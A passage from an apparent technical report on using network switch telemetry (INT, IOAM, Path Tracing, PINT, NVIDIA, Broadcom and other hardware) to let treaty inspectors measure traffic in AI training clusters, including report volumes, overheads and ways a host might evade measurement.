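SD-Fabric is one example of what an operator might choose. Each switch normally sends one report per second for each flow, and sends more if the flow's route or queue changes or if its delay changes by more than a set amount, 256 nanoseconds by default. If the delay in a queue exceeds a limit, the switch reports every packet in that queue, up to 1,024 reports. These rules suit an engineer looking for faults. They would show an inspector which servers communicate and by what route, but not how much data they exchange. A 400-gigabit port can send about 12 million full-size packets per second, and a single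 report on a flow of that size looks the same as a report on a flow of ten packets.

SD-Fabric sends its reports over the same links as ordinary traffic. The Open Networking Foundation warns that whatever causes a switch to drop a packet, such as a missing route, may cause it to drop the report about that packet too. An inspector would probably prefer a separate network for the reports, so that they would not be lost when the cluster is congested.

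### IOAM, Inband Flow Analyzer and Path Tracing

The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which sets technical standards for the internet, has a similar system called IOAM. *Data Fields for In Situ Operations, Administration, and Maintenance (IOAM)* (Brockners, Bhandari and Mizrahi, 2022) defines two ways for a packet to carry records. In the incremental version, each switch inserts its record and the packet grows, as in INT-MD. In the pre-allocated version, the first device reserves space for all the records and later devices fill it in, which suits software that forwards packets.

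IOAM records about the same information as INT in less space. A switch can record its identity, ports, arrival time, delay and queue depth in 24 bytes. It doesn't need to record the departure time, because an analyst can add the delay to the arrival time. Five switches would add 120 bytes, plus an 8-byte IOAM header and whatever the surrounding protocol requires. The delay is always in nanoseconds, but the queue depth is still measured in memory buffers, whose size depends on the chip.

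IOAM's identity field also makes skipped switches easier to find. It includes the packet's hop limit, which each router reduces by one, even if it does not support IOAM. If two neighboring records show hop limits of 62 and 60, the packet crossed a router between them that left no record. With INT, an analyst needs the cabling map to find such a gap. The INT working group described a similar hop-limit check but left its header format to a later version.

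IOAM also has space for treaty fields, because an operator can define the meaning of a 4-byte field, an 8-byte field and a variable-length field. The records can take up to 508 bytes in total, so five records of 24 bytes would leave 388 free. A separate option is meant to prove that a packet passed through particular devices, which concerns false records more than measurement.

The main obstacle to using IOAM in an AI cluster is where to put its data in the packet. Brockners and colleagues list possible carriers, including IPv6 and several protocols that wrap one packet inside another, but not a plain IPv4 packet with a UDP header, which many RoCE networks use. The INT specification covers that case and mentions RoCE. IOAM also has a direct-export option, in which the packet carries only the instructions and each device sends its own report. The P4.org group modeled INT-MX on this option.

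Inband Flow Analyzer (IFA) is a proposal in an Internet-Draft, a working document that anyone can submit to the IETF. According to the INT specification, applying INT-MD to packet copies or probes gives a result similar to IFA. Copies would be more useful to an inspector than probes, because a copy has the headers of a real packet from the workload.

*Path Tracing in SRv6 networks* (Filsfils, Abdelsalam and colleagues, 2023) describes a method that relies on probes, small IPv6 packets that a source sends at a fixed rate with space already reserved for the records. Each switch adds at most 3 bytes, which hold a number for the outgoing port, the load on that port and a shortened timestamp. A 40-byte header can cover 14 hops. This Internet-Draft expired in April 2024.

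The small size limits precision. The load has only 16 levels, and the time has only 256 values before it starts again from zero. With steps of 64 nanoseconds, for example, the time would repeat every 16 microseconds, so the 41.8-microsecond delay in the worked example would be ambiguous. The operator could choose longer steps but would lose detail about short delays.

Probes would also give an inspector less information about the workload. They could show that a link was busy at a certain moment, and frequent probes might reveal the rhythm of a training job, but they could not identify which servers were sending the data. Their advantage is that they leave the host's own packets unchanged, so the host might accept them more easily.

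Path Tracing has the clearest evidence of working on different makers' equipment. Filsfils and colleagues report successful tests at full speed on Cisco switches and routers, including models with Broadcom and Tofino chips, and on a Marvell chip. Companies contributed to the INT and IOAM documents, but that does not show that their switches support those formats.

| Format | What travels in the packet | Bytes added for five switches | Support |
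|---|---|---|---|
| INT-XD | Nothing extra | 0 | P4.org specification; SD-Fabric uses this mode |
| INT-MX | Instructions | 16 | P4.org specification |
| INT-MD | Instructions and records | 176 | P4.org specification |
| IOAM trace | Instructions and records | 128, plus the carrier protocol | IETF standard, edited by engineers from Cisco, Thoughtspot and Huawei |
| IFA | Similar to INT-MD on copies or probes | 0 in the original packets | Internet-Draft |
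| Path Tracing | Short records, in probes only | 0 in ordinary packets; a 40-byte header in each probe | Expired Internet-Draft, tested on chips from Cisco, Broadcom, Marvell and the Tofino line |

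## What can the switches now sold for AI clusters record?

The switches on sale for AI clusters in 2026 are much better at measuring ports than at following packets. NVIDIA's switches can report, 10,000 times per second, how many bytes cross a port, but NVIDIA documents no function that records each packet's whole route. Broadcom, Arista and Cisco do advertise in-band telemetry, which Broadcom and Arista base on Inband Flow Analyzer (IFA) instead of the P4.org format. Few of these products let customers program the forwarding chip, and Intel has stopped developing its programmable Tofino chips.

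### NVIDIA Spectrum-X

Spectrum-X combines NVIDIA's Spectrum switches with its network cards. Khashab, Gran Alcoz and colleagues (2026) report in *NVIDIA Spectrum-X* that tens of customers' clusters use it, with more than a million GPUs in all. They work for NVIDIA, so these are the company's own figures.

The function closest to the byte-counting program described earlier is reading a port's counters in rapid succession. According to NVIDIA's *High Frequency Telemetry*, Spectrum-4 and later switches can read a port's sent and received bytes and packets, and the amount of data in its queues, every 100 to 12,750 microseconds, with a default of 5,000. At the fastest setting, the switch takes 100 readings in the time of one 10-millisecond window in the P4 example. Operators don't have to write a program to use this function.

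But each reading covers a whole port. In a cluster of 256 servers with one port each, the leaf switches would supply 256 totals for data sent and 256 for data received, whereas the P4 program counted traffic separately for each of 65,536 sender-receiver pairs. The totals would show when a server was busy, but many patterns of communication could produce the same totals.

NVIDIA built the function for finding faults, and it has limits that matter for permanent monitoring. A streaming session lasts at most one hour, and then the operator has to switch the export off and on again. This leaves a gap, although the port's ordinary byte counter would still show how much traffic passed during it. The function does not work on ports that use eight electrical lanes, which include ports 1 to 64 of a Spectrum-4 switch unless the operator splits them into smaller ports. The switch can send the stream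 to only one destination, so either the host's engineers or the inspector would have to rely on copies from the other.

The files are also large. According to NVIDIA, one counter on one port produces about 90 megabytes in 10 seconds at the fastest setting. That is 900 bytes per reading, most of it presumably labels and formatting, since the number itself fits in 8 bytes. A 128-port switch with two counters of bytes on each port would produce about 2.3 gigabytes per second at that setting, or 46 megabytes per second at the default interval.

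Histograms give finer timing but lose the order of events. According to NVIDIA's *ASIC Monitoring*, the switch samples a queue's length every 1,024 nanoseconds by default and increments one of ten counters, depending on the length. The operator can collect the totals once per second. They show how often the queue was long during that second, but not when. Spectrum-2 and later switches can make similar histograms of packet delay and of the traffic on a port. The sampling interval for traffic can be as short as 128 nanoseconds.

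Poorly chosen ranges can make a histogram almost useless. In NVIDIA's example, the highest range starts at 13,248 bytes, or about three full-size RoCE packets, so a queue of four packets and a queue of 500 would both fall into it. An inspector would need to agree on the ranges with the host beforehand.

Port measurements can still reveal a good deal about a job. Khashab and colleagues found that during a tightly coupled collective operation, a healthy network card either sends at full speed or waits, so a histogram of its traffic has two peaks. A card in a slow server doesn't show this pattern. In another case, rapid counter readings showed brief drops in traffic during a training benchmark. Engineers traced the drops to a background process using up the server's resources, then found a wrong setting in the communication software. However, these engineers knew which job was running and could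 look inside the servers, and an inspector might have neither advantage.

When a packet is lost, a service on NVIDIA's switches reports the packet's addresses, the ports, the time and the reason for the loss. According to NVIDIA's *What Just Happened (WJH)*, the service can also report when a queue, or the time a packet spends in the switch, crosses a limit. NVIDIA's *What's New* records that version 5.18 of Cumulus Linux, the company's operating system for switches, added commands in 2026 for setting these limits and filtering the packets.

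Drop reports would reveal little about normal training traffic. Spectrum-X makes senders pause before a buffer overflows, and Khashab and colleagues say that losses are rare in a healthy network. The service that reports drops also reports cabling faults, which may be more useful. It records when a port goes down, how often the port has changed state and whether a cable is missing. An inspector could learn that someone had disconnected a cable, perhaps to route it around a monitored switch.

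NVIDIA's *Latency Monitoring* describes probes that measure round-trip delay between leaf and spine switches at most once per second. The measurements do not cover the links to the GPU servers, and they show the delays of the probes, not those of the workload's packets.

NVIDIA's *Networking for the Era of AI* (2025) mentions in-band telemetry, which the switch sends to the network card so that the card can adjust its speed. The term probably means something simpler than INT's lists of records, since Khashab and colleagues describe the signals as congestion marks and probes that measure round-trip time.

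### Packets that each take their own route

With Spectrum-X, a record of one packet's route also doesn't reliably indicate the route of the next. The switch chooses a port for each packet separately, rather than calculating a route from the packet's header. It checks queue lengths at intervals of less than a microsecond and sends the packet to one of the ports with the shortest queues, so two successive packets between the same GPUs may cross different spine switches. Khashab and colleagues report that more than 97 percent of production traffic can arrive out of order as a result. NVIDIA has also released MRC, an open specification for spreading traffic over all available paths.

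The largest clusters divide traffic even before it reaches a switch. An 800-gigabit-per-second network card can have four 200-gigabit connections, each to a separate network called a plane. The card chooses a plane for each packet, avoiding planes with congestion or failed links. An inspector would have to add up readings from leaf switches in all four planes to learn how much a server sent. An inspector who left out one plane would normally miss about a quarter of the traffic, and more if the card was avoiding the other planes.

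Comparing planes requires accurate clocks. NVIDIA recommends PTP, a protocol that keeps switches' clocks within about a microsecond of each other. But the SN6600_LD, a Spectrum-6 switch that became generally available with Cumulus Linux 5.18, does not support PTP in that release. The alternative, NTP, is often accurate only to about a millisecond, ten times the shortest interval between counter readings. An inspector may therefore be less able to establish the order of events on the newest hardware than on the previous generation.

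### Broadcom, Arista, Cisco and Xsight Labs

Broadcom sells forwarding chips to many switch makers. Its Tomahawk family is the fastest, and its Trident family is more programmable. ServeTheHome's *Broadcom Tomahawk 6 Launched for 1.6TbE Generation* reports that the newest Tomahawk has a capacity of 102.4 terabits per second, eight times that of Tofino 2, and mentions improved telemetry.

More detail is available for Tomahawk 4, an older chip in the family. When it launched in 2019, Converge Digest reported that it supported IFA 2.0 and postcards and gave visibility into every packet drop and congestion event on the chip. Tomahawk 6 probably keeps these functions, but a treaty should not rely on that until Broadcom confirms it.

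Tomahawk 4 also contains four small general-purpose processors that can summarize statistics. An inspector's software might be able to run on them, even though the chip's forwarding functions are mostly fixed. The software could add up or filter the chip's counters but could not create new ones.

Trident chips can do more. Their programs are written in NPL, Broadcom's counterpart to P4. According to the data sheet for one NPL chip, Broadcom offers customers a compiler for their own programs, as well as ready-made programs it has tested. The programs can define packet traces, drop records, counters and other monitors. This is the clearest evidence that a customer can still buy a chip from a major maker and write telemetry programs for it.

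Trident 5's drawback is its speed. Abachy, a site that reposted the launch text, gives the chip's maximum as 16 terabits per second, less than a sixth of Tomahawk 6's capacity, and describes it as suited to enterprise networks. An inspector would also depend on Broadcom's compiler, whereas anyone can examine Tofino's.

Arista, which builds switches and their operating system, has offered IFA on some products for several years. Ratnakar (2021), in an Arista note updated in March 2025, explains that IFA gathers path, delay, queue and congestion information for individual flows. Of the functions considered here, IFA comes closest to providing the five-switch record in the earlier example. Some models support only the older IFA 1.0, so an inspector would need to know the exact model and software version.

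Cisco lists in-band network telemetry, detection of very short traffic bursts, congestion signals and packet timestamps among the features of its AI networks. Some of its switches use its own Silicon One chips and others use NVIDIA's Spectrum chips, and the two kinds may not record the same things. Cisco describes Silicon One as programmable in P4, which would make it flexible as well as fast. But customers normally get their programs from Cisco, so an inspector would probably need Cisco's help to write one.

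Xsight Labs, a smaller company, markets its X2 chip as fully programmable. The chip has a capacity of 12.8 terabits per second and is a natural candidate to replace Tofino 2 in research and in specialized switches. X2 has not been confirmed to come with any telemetry program ready for use in an AI cluster.

| Platform | Per-packet path data | Latency and queue data | Drop reports | User programmability | Year of source |
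|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NVIDIA Spectrum-X | Some routing decisions, but no documented record of the whole route | Queue readings every 100 microseconds or slower; histograms of queues and delays | Addresses, ports, time and reason | Settings in Cumulus Linux | 2025–2026 |
| Broadcom Tomahawk | IFA 2.0 on Tomahawk 4; unconfirmed on Tomahawk 6 | Congestion events on Tomahawk 4 | All drops on the chip, on Tomahawk 4 | Software on small built-in processors; forwarding mostly fixed | 2019 for Tomahawk 4, 2025 for Tomahawk 6 |
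| Broadcom Trident | IFA 2.0 on Trident 5 | Traffic and queue state | Programmable on at least one NPL chip | Customer programs in NPL on at least one chip | 2023 for Trident 5; NPL data sheet undated |
| Arista | IFA 1.0 or 2.0 | Delay, queue and congestion information | Unconfirmed | Depends on the chip | 2025 |
| Cisco AI switches | In-band telemetry, format unconfirmed | Short bursts and timestamps | Unconfirmed | P4, but normally through Cisco | Undated |
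| Xsight Labs X2 | Depends on the program | Depends on the program | Depends on the program | Marketed as fully programmable | Unconfirmed |

The makers differ more than the table shows. "In-band telemetry" can mean a record from every switch on a route or a single congestion mark, and a feature on one model may be missing from another by the same company.

### The end of Tofino

Intel announced in January 2023 that it would stop investing in network switching products, including future Tofino chips, but it continued to support existing customers. In early 2025 it open-sourced the compiler and the other software mentioned earlier.

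Researchers still use the chip. In *EPIC*, Yuan, Nie and colleagues (2026) used it to test a system in which switches add gradients together during training. Collective operations ran up to 1.59 times as fast with the system as without it.

Results on Tofino are good evidence that a measurement is possible, but they do not show that a host could install the same program in a new AI cluster. For one thing, Tofino 2 can serve only 32 ports at 400 gigabits per second, while Tomahawk 6 can serve 256. In a two-tier network that runs at full speed, each leaf switch uses half its ports for network cards and half for spine switches. Such a network, built from switches with *k* ports, can therefore connect at most *k*²/2 network cards.

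Tofino 2: 32² ÷ 2 = 512 network cards

Tomahawk 6: 256² ÷ 2 = 32,768 network cards

A third tier would raise the Tofino limit to 8,192 cards, but it would add switches, cables and delay. No company is likely to build a frontier training cluster this way just to make inspection easier.

Tofino could still be used at a narrow point in the network. If a treaty restricted the links between groups of chips, as Scher and Thiergart suggest, a few programmable switches could handle the remaining traffic. They could count every sender-receiver pair, while ordinary switches carried the heavy traffic inside each group. Because nobody makes Tofino any more, the parties would need a stock of spares or a second chip that can run an equivalent program.

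For the main network, an inspector has fewer options in 2026. The host could use Trident or X2 chips and accept lower capacity, or Cisco could cooperate on a program for Silicon One. Otherwise, the parties could agree only on a list of settings. This last option is probably the most realistic because it requires the least from the host, but it limits the inspector to the measurements that network engineers wanted.

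### Congestion signals and SONiC

Switches send out some information because network cards need it. The Ultra Ethernet Consortium, an industry group that develops Ethernet for AI and scientific computing, published its first specification in June 2025. The specification's congestion control methods rely mainly on congestion marks and, on switches that support it, packet trimming.

A switch adds a congestion mark to a packet by changing the two-bit Explicit Congestion Notification (ECN) field in the IP header when its queue exceeds a limit. The receiver then signals the sender to slow down. The mark shows that the packet met a long queue somewhere, but it does not identify the switch, the queue length or the other senders.

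Packet trimming gives more precise information about losses. When a queue is full, the switch cuts off the packet's payload and forwards only the header. The receiver can then request the missing data instead of waiting to see if it arrives. A trimmed header is in effect a drop report, but it goes to the host's network card rather than to a monitoring system. An inspector could collect these reports only from the card or from a copy of the traffic.

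Byte counters are much more useful than congestion signals for measuring workloads. According to NVIDIA, a Spectrum-X switch marks packets to signal congestion only when it can no longer relieve the congestion by choosing other ports. A well-balanced training job could therefore fill every link without causing any marks.

SONiC is open-source software for operating switches. Microsoft started it, and it now runs on chips from several makers. It reads counters for ports, queues and buffers through a common programming interface and can stream them to a collector. It can also copy selected packets and send samples of traffic to a monitoring system. SONiC appeals to inspectors because anyone can read and compile much of the switch's control software.

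Chips that share the common interface can still differ in what they report, because SONiC can read only the measurements that the chip supports and that the maker's driver, often closed software, makes available. For example, NVIDIA's *Configure and Monitor What Just Happened* describes narrower support for the company's drop reports on SONiC than on Cumulus Linux. The same switch could therefore give an inspector different records depending on which operating system the host installed.

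### Programmable network cards

Fully programmable hardware is easier to find in network cards than in fast switches. AMD's *AI Networking Built for Scale* (2026) describes cards with P4 engines for AI clusters. The Vulcano cards provide up to 2.4 terabits per second for each GPU, and the earlier Pollara card runs at 400 gigabits per second. AMD's Salina processor serves the front-end network, which connects a cluster to users and storage. AMD's *High-Performance Front-End Networking* describes Salina as fully P4 programmable.

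NVIDIA's network cards can also run additional code. Slides from Hot Chips (2025), a chip design conference, show that the ConnectX-8 card has 16 small processor cores for running network algorithms. Broadcom (2017) had already paired network cards with switches in its system for the Trident 3 switch chip. The cards started and ended the telemetry, added data to packets and reported the results to a collector.

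In a cluster with several planes, a network card has an advantage over a leaf switch because all of the card's traffic passes through it before dividing among the planes. A program on the card could therefore count the bytes sent to each destination without combining records from each plane. A card on the front-end network could measure traffic to and from users, which might help distinguish a system that is answering requests from one that is training.

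Programs on the network cards would give an inspector more to check. AMD's cost comparison for a network of 32,000 GPUs assumes 1,500 switches and between 32,000 and 64,000 optical modules for the network cards, so there would be at least 20 times as many connections to check at the cards as there are switches. Each card also sits inside the host's server, where the host could add an ordinary card to carry traffic past the monitored one. A leaf switch would still carry that traffic if the extra card used the same network, so programs on the cards would work best alongside switch records.

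### Networks that need other measurements

The Ethernet functions described above do not cover scale-up links. Khashab and colleagues, for example, exclude NVLink from their description of Spectrum-X. NVIDIA's GPU management software, DCGM, can report how many bytes each GPU sends and receives over NVLink. These totals could reveal heavy communication within a rack that does not pass through the leaf switches. However, they do not identify the GPU at the other end, and they come through software on the host's own server.

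AMD says the management software for its 72-GPU Helios racks similarly provides telemetry and real-time information about the scale-up switches, but it does not list the measurements. The scale-up links in one rack can carry up to 260 terabytes per second, several times the rack's scale-out capacity. Mouser's *Broadcom BCM78910 102.4Tb/s Tomahawk® 6 Ethernet Switches* lists the chip for both scale-up and scale-out networks, so some racks could eventually use the same switch functions inside and outside.

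An optical circuit switch connects one fiber to another, typically by turning small mirrors, and the light passes through without becoming an electrical signal. The switch can report which fibers it has connected and how strong the light is, but it doesn't process packets, so it has no packet headers or queues to record. Its settings would still help an inspector keep the cabling map up to date, since the host can change the connections without moving a cable.

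InfiniBand switches do handle packets, but they use NVIDIA's own management software instead of the Ethernet functions above. This software, called UFM, collects its main telemetry every 30 seconds by default and a second set of measurements every 300 seconds. Operators can change these intervals, although NVIDIA warns that doing so may affect performance. Totals taken every 30 seconds would reveal a long training run but not the individual gradient exchanges within it.

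Some InfiniBand switches can also reduce the traffic an inspector would want to count, using a function called SHARP that adds the GPUs' numbers together as the data passes through. Each GPU sends its data only once, so the same training job can cause about half as much traffic. An inspector comparing byte totals with a declared model would need to know whether SHARP was on.

EPIC, the system that Yuan and colleagues tested on Tofino, would bring similar calculations to Ethernet. Servers would exchange data with a nearby switch instead of directly with each other, so a count of server pairs would miss much of the communication. But each server would first send the switch a message stating the type and size of the collective operation, and a record of these messages would describe the workload more directly than a byte counter. Because the host's software writes the messages, the record would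 be another unverified claim by the host until the inspector compared it with the traffic.

Yuan and colleagues also provide some evidence about switch design in China. Their consortium, which includes Alibaba Cloud, Lenovo and the Chinese switch-chip maker Centec, checked a hardware design for the new functions. The design could process 3.2 terabits per second and would occupy 4.89 square millimeters of a 28-nanometer chip. This suggests that adding such functions is feasible, but the design is for calculations on gradients, not telemetry, and it is not a finished switch. Little public evidence shows what Chinese switches record, so a treaty that covered Chinese data centers would need documents and tests for the switch models in use there.

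## Can every packet be recorded without slowing the cluster?

A switch could probably send a record of every packet it forwards, but a large AI cluster would produce about ten exabytes of records per day, far more than anyone would store. Writing the records into the packets also interferes with RoCE traffic. An inspector can avoid both problems by having the switches count all traffic and report only a small sample of packets in full.

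### The volume of reports

A RoCE packet with a full payload takes up about 4,200 bytes on the link. A switch chip of the previous generation, with a capacity of 51.2 terabits per second, can therefore forward

51.2 × 10¹² ÷ (4,200 × 8) ≈ 1.5 billion packets per second.

The INT-XD reports in the earlier example were about 120 bytes each. Even at 100 bytes per report, one switch would send 1.2 terabits of reports per second, or 13 petabytes per day.

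The table repeats the calculation for a 102.4-terabit chip such as Tomahawk 6 and for the two-tier network that can be built from such chips, which connects 32,768 network cards through 256 leaf switches and 128 spine switches.

| | Packets forwarded per second | Reports per second | Reports per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| One 51.2 Tb/s switch | 1.5 billion | 1.2 terabits | 13 petabytes |
| One 102.4 Tb/s switch | 3.0 billion | 2.4 terabits | 26 petabytes |
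| 384 switches of 102.4 Tb/s | 1.2 trillion | 940 terabits | 10 exabytes |

The last row counts each packet three times, because a packet between distant servers crosses three switches. With INT-MD, the last switch would combine the three records into one report, but this would reduce the volume by less than half.

The figures also assume that every port is full all day. *Direct Telemetry Access* (Langlet, Ben-Basat and colleagues, 2022) takes 40 percent as a standard load for a switch. At that load the cluster would still produce about 4 exabytes per day, enough to fill 135,000 hard drives of 30 terabytes each.

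Receiving the reports is much harder than sending them. They amount to only 2.4 percent of the traffic through each switch, so a Tomahawk 6 could send them through seven of its 256 ports. But Langlet and colleagues cite a figure of 12 processor cores for receiving 148 million packets per second, which implies about 95,000 cores for this cluster at full load. Those cores would only take the reports off the network. In a test of Confluo, a leading collection system, organizing and storing the reports took almost 11 times as much processing as receiving them.

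Their own system avoids most of this work by having a switch write the reports directly into the collector's memory, so one collector could take in more than 90 million route records per second. The cluster would still need about 4,300 collectors, or one for every eight network cards.

### What happens when the record travels in the packet

INT-MD can record a full-size packet only if the links' size limit leaves room for the extra bytes, such as the 176 in the earlier five-switch example. According to the *In-band Network Telemetry (INT) Dataplane Specification*, the first switch cannot start INT for a packet that has no room even for the fixed header. The packet then travels without a record or the flag that would show one is missing.

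A host could exploit this by setting the limit just above the size of a full RoCE packet. Only small packets would then carry records, and nearly all the gradient data travels in full-size ones. An inspector who relied on INT-MD would have to check the size limit on every link. The host could make room for records by using smaller packets, but the next standard RoCE payload down is 2,048 bytes, which would double the number of packets.

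Changing a packet's port number can send it along a different route, which disrupts RoCE more than most traffic. *HPCC* (Li, Miao and colleagues, 2019) describes RoCE networks at the Chinese company Alibaba in which a receiver that detects a gap requests everything from the missing packet onward again. One recorded packet that took a slower route could therefore make the sender repeat many packets that had arrived intact. Spectrum-X cards accept packets in any order, so they would not have this problem.

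RoCE also has its own integrity check, a 4-byte value at the end of each packet. The sending card calculates it from the payload and the header fields that shouldn't change in transit. Those fields include the UDP port number and the packet's length, both of which INT can change. The receiving card discards any packet whose value doesn't match, so the last switch must remove every INT byte and restore the original fields exactly to make the old value correct again. The switch could not easily calculate a new value instead, because a switch program doesn't have access to the full payload. If the host forgot to turn on removal at one port, the server behind that port would lose every packet that carried a record.

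The extra bytes also make it harder for the network to avoid losing packets. Most RoCE networks use priority flow control (PFC), in which a switch signals its neighbor to pause before a buffer overflows. Suppose a server sends at 400 gigabits per second and the leaf switch adds 48 bytes to each packet. The outgoing link must then carry 1.1 percent more than the server sent. After 10 milliseconds, about 5.7 megabytes would be waiting for that link alone, and the switch would have to slow or pause the sender.

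Pauses can spread from switch to switch. Li and colleagues found that about 10 percent of the pauses in one part of Alibaba's network reached three switches away, and that the worst case blocked a quarter of a data center's network capacity. However, Khashab and colleagues report no runaway pauses in more than two years of operating Spectrum-X. In a well-tuned cluster, the network cards are more likely to settle at a speed 1 or 2 percent lower.

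The INT working group also recommends leaving INT off traffic that lacks congestion control, since such traffic would not slow down to make room for the extra bytes. RoCE runs over UDP, which has no congestion control of its own, but the network cards normally control RoCE's sending rate, so it would usually be suitable for INT.

INT-XD avoids all these side effects because it doesn't modify the packets. This makes it a much better choice for an inspector in a RoCE cluster, even though the collector has to match reports from different switches.

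### Ways to record less

An inspector could reduce the load by watching only some of the servers, which would give complete records for those servers and nothing about the others. Choosing whole servers would be better than choosing pairs, because in a common form of gradient exchange each chip sends to only one neighbor, so most random pairs would never communicate. But watching 1 percent of the traffic would still produce about 100 petabytes per day in the example cluster.

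Sampling a small fraction of packets is more flexible. Langlet and colleagues calculate that a 6.4-terabit switch sampling 0.5 percent of packets could send 19 million reports per second, which implies packets of only about 84 bytes. With full-size RoCE packets, the same switch would send about 380,000 reports per second, so an AI cluster is easier to sample than their figure suggests.

An inspector can estimate total traffic accurately from a sample of packets, but can miss short transfers. In the DeepSeek-R1 example, each node sends about 330 million packets per training step. A sample of one packet in 1,048,576 (2²⁰, a convenient number for a switch) would contain about 315 of them, enough to estimate the node's traffic in that step to within about 6 percent. Over a day of such steps, the error would fall below 0.1 percent. A one-gigabyte transfer, however, has only about 244,000 packets,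 and sampling at this rate would miss it entirely almost 80 percent of the time. Catching falsified records may require a different rate.

A switch can also report only changes and problems. NetSeer, a research system that does this, sends about 950,000 records per second from a 6.4-terabit switch. Like drop reports, these records would reveal little about a steady, well-run training job. The method also works badly with Spectrum-X, where successive packets take different routes. A switch that reported every route change would send almost as many reports as one that reported every packet.

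Counting in the switch's registers is the only one of these methods that includes every packet. The earlier byte-counting program sends about 210 megabytes per second from each switch, however many packets pass, whereas full reports from a 102.4-terabit switch would take about 305 gigabytes per second. Counters don't record each packet's route or delay. *Deterministic and Probabilistic P4-Enabled Lightweight In-Band Network Telemetry* (2024) describes LightGuardian, which combines the two approaches by keeping approximate counts for each flow in the switches and using in-band telemetry.

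### PINT: spreading one record over many packets

*PINT* (Ben Basat, Antichi and colleagues, 2020) reduces the record in each packet to as little as one bit. The paper first simulates a network of 64 servers to measure how much ordinary INT slows transfers. When the network was about 70 percent busy, adding 48 bytes to each packet increased the average time to complete a transfer by 10 percent, and 108 bytes increased it by 25 percent. The simulation used packets of up to 1,500 bytes and traffic from web searches, so the effect on an AI cluster with 4,096-byte payloads would probably be smaller.

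PINT (probabilistic in-band network telemetry) gives each packet a small field of fixed size, and the switches on the route take turns using it. Each switch applies the same hash function to the packet's identifying fields and to its own position on the route, and the result determines whether it writes in the field. On a route with three switches, the first always writes its number. The second overwrites it with probability 1/2, and the third does so with probability 1/3. The chance that each number is still there at the end is then the same:

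First switch: 1 × 1/2 × 2/3 = 1/3

Second switch: 1/2 × 2/3 = 1/3

Third switch: 1/3

The server that analyzes the packets applies the same hash function, so it can work out which switch wrote in each one. It needs 5.5 packets on average to learn all three numbers. Longer routes require more packets, and much of the wait is for a packet written by the last missing switch. For 25 switches, the median is 89 packets.

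To reduce the number of packets a server needs, the switches combine several of their numbers in some packets using exclusive-or (XOR). A server that knows all but one of the combined numbers can then calculate the missing one. With two switches, mixing ordinary and combined packets reduces the average from 3 packets to 2.67.

PINT also shortens the numbers. Instead of its 32-bit switch number, a switch can write an 8-bit hash of that number and the packet's identity. The server compares this hash with the one that each known switch would have written. In the 384-switch cluster, one or two wrong switches would typically match a single packet by chance, but a second packet would almost always rule them out. For measurements such as delay, the switch rounds the value on a logarithmic scale, which reduces it from 32 bits to 16 with an error of about 0.25 percent.

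In an emulated network of 753 switches, PINT needed an average of 42 packets to identify a route of 59 switches, using 16 bits per packet. Older methods needed at least 1,000 packets. In another test, Ben Basat and colleagues used the 16 bits for three purposes at once. Every packet carried route information, along with delays in 15 out of 16 packets and congestion-control signals in the rest. Compared with running each function alone, the error in the median delay rose by 0.7 percent and short transfers took 6.6 percent longer.

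These results transfer poorly to current AI clusters. PINT assumes that all packets of a flow take the same route, while Spectrum-X spreads them over many. PINT can follow several routes at once, but only by adding more bits. It also modifies every packet, so the last switch has to restore each one for RoCE's integrity check. That switch still extracts a field from every packet, so the collector receives just as many records, although they are smaller.

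A simpler scheme may suit a two-tier cluster. The cabling map shows which leaf switches the two servers use, so only the spine switch is unknown. With 128 spine switches, 7 bits would identify the whole route of a single packet. The scheme is an inference from the network's layout, and no published system appears to use it.

Other probabilistic methods save less. *Deterministic and Probabilistic P4-Enabled Lightweight In-Band Network Telemetry* reports, for example, that INT-label cuts the number of uploaded telemetry packets by 35.2 percent, whereas the example cluster needs a reduction by a factor of many thousands.

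### Two networks that did record every packet

AmLight, a research network that links the United States and Latin America, began using INT in 2020. *Deploying per-packet telemetry in a long-haul network* (Bezerra, Brito and colleagues) describes a system in which each Tofino switch adds up to 24 bytes to every packet in the flows the operator selects. A 40 Gbps flow of 9,000-byte packets crossing six switches produces almost 600,000 reports per second, or 1.4 Gbps. The reports travel over a separate management network, so they don't compete with users' traffic.

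The INT records showed events that ordinary monitoring had blurred. During one two-minute period, they showed five bursts of about five seconds each, at 38 to 50 gigabits per second. Ordinary monitoring, which took readings every 15 seconds, showed only two longer bursts, peaking at 13 gigabits per second.

AmLight's international links have a total capacity of about 1.2 terabits per second, roughly as much as three ports in an AI cluster. Each collector, a server with 24 processor cores, can handle 2 million reports per second. A single 400-gigabit port full of RoCE packets would need six collectors, and a Tomahawk 6 switch would need about 1,500. AmLight's collectors read every report but normally save bandwidth figures only every 100 to 500 milliseconds.

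Bezerra and colleagues found that adding the INT header took less than 0.45 microseconds, too little for users of a long-distance network to notice. The delay would matter more in an AI cluster, but probably not much, since Khashab and colleagues measured a 99th-percentile latency of 8 to 9 microseconds for Spectrum-X under load.

Alibaba's HPCC system uses INT to control how fast servers send data. Each switch adds 8 bytes to a packet that record the outgoing port's speed, the time, the queue length and a running total of bytes sent. The receiver returns this information to the sender, which uses it to calculate a new sending rate. Five switches add at most 42 bytes. On a test network of 32 servers at half load, the 99th-percentile queue was 22.9 kilobytes, compared with 2.1 megabytes under the usual control method. Alibaba has since deployed HPCC, but the published measurements come from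 this test network and from simulations.

HPCC could use a record from every packet because nobody had to collect the records. The sender reads each one, adjusts its sending speed, and then no longer needs it. HPCC also didn't need to remove INT data before delivery, because Li and colleagues programmed the network cards to read it. An inspector needs records that are kept and sent to someone other than the host, so HPCC's low overhead is weak evidence about the overhead of inspection.

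Equipment makers took an interest in the idea. *HPCC++* (Miao, Liu and colleagues, 2021) proposed an enhanced version to the IETF and had contributors from Alibaba, Intel, Mellanox and Microsoft. The 2023 draft by An, Gao and colleagues added contributors from Broadcom and Cisco, and was due to expire in January 2024. Neither draft shows that anyone used the system in an AI cluster.

No account published since 2025 appears to describe a production AI cluster that records every packet. The closest is a proposal, *Accurate Distributed Tracing for Large-Scale AI Infrastructure* (Elbakoury and Sharma, 2026), which would use INT to correct timing errors in a RoCE cluster of 2,048 nodes. It reports 99.1 percent accuracy in tracing faults to their causes, but describes that figure as illustrative, and its physical tests used only five nodes. NVIDIA runs its Spectrum-X networks with simpler congestion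 signals and port counters. The largest operators evidently manage without a record of every packet, so an inspector who wanted one would be asking for equipment that the host would not otherwise buy.

### A practical recording rate

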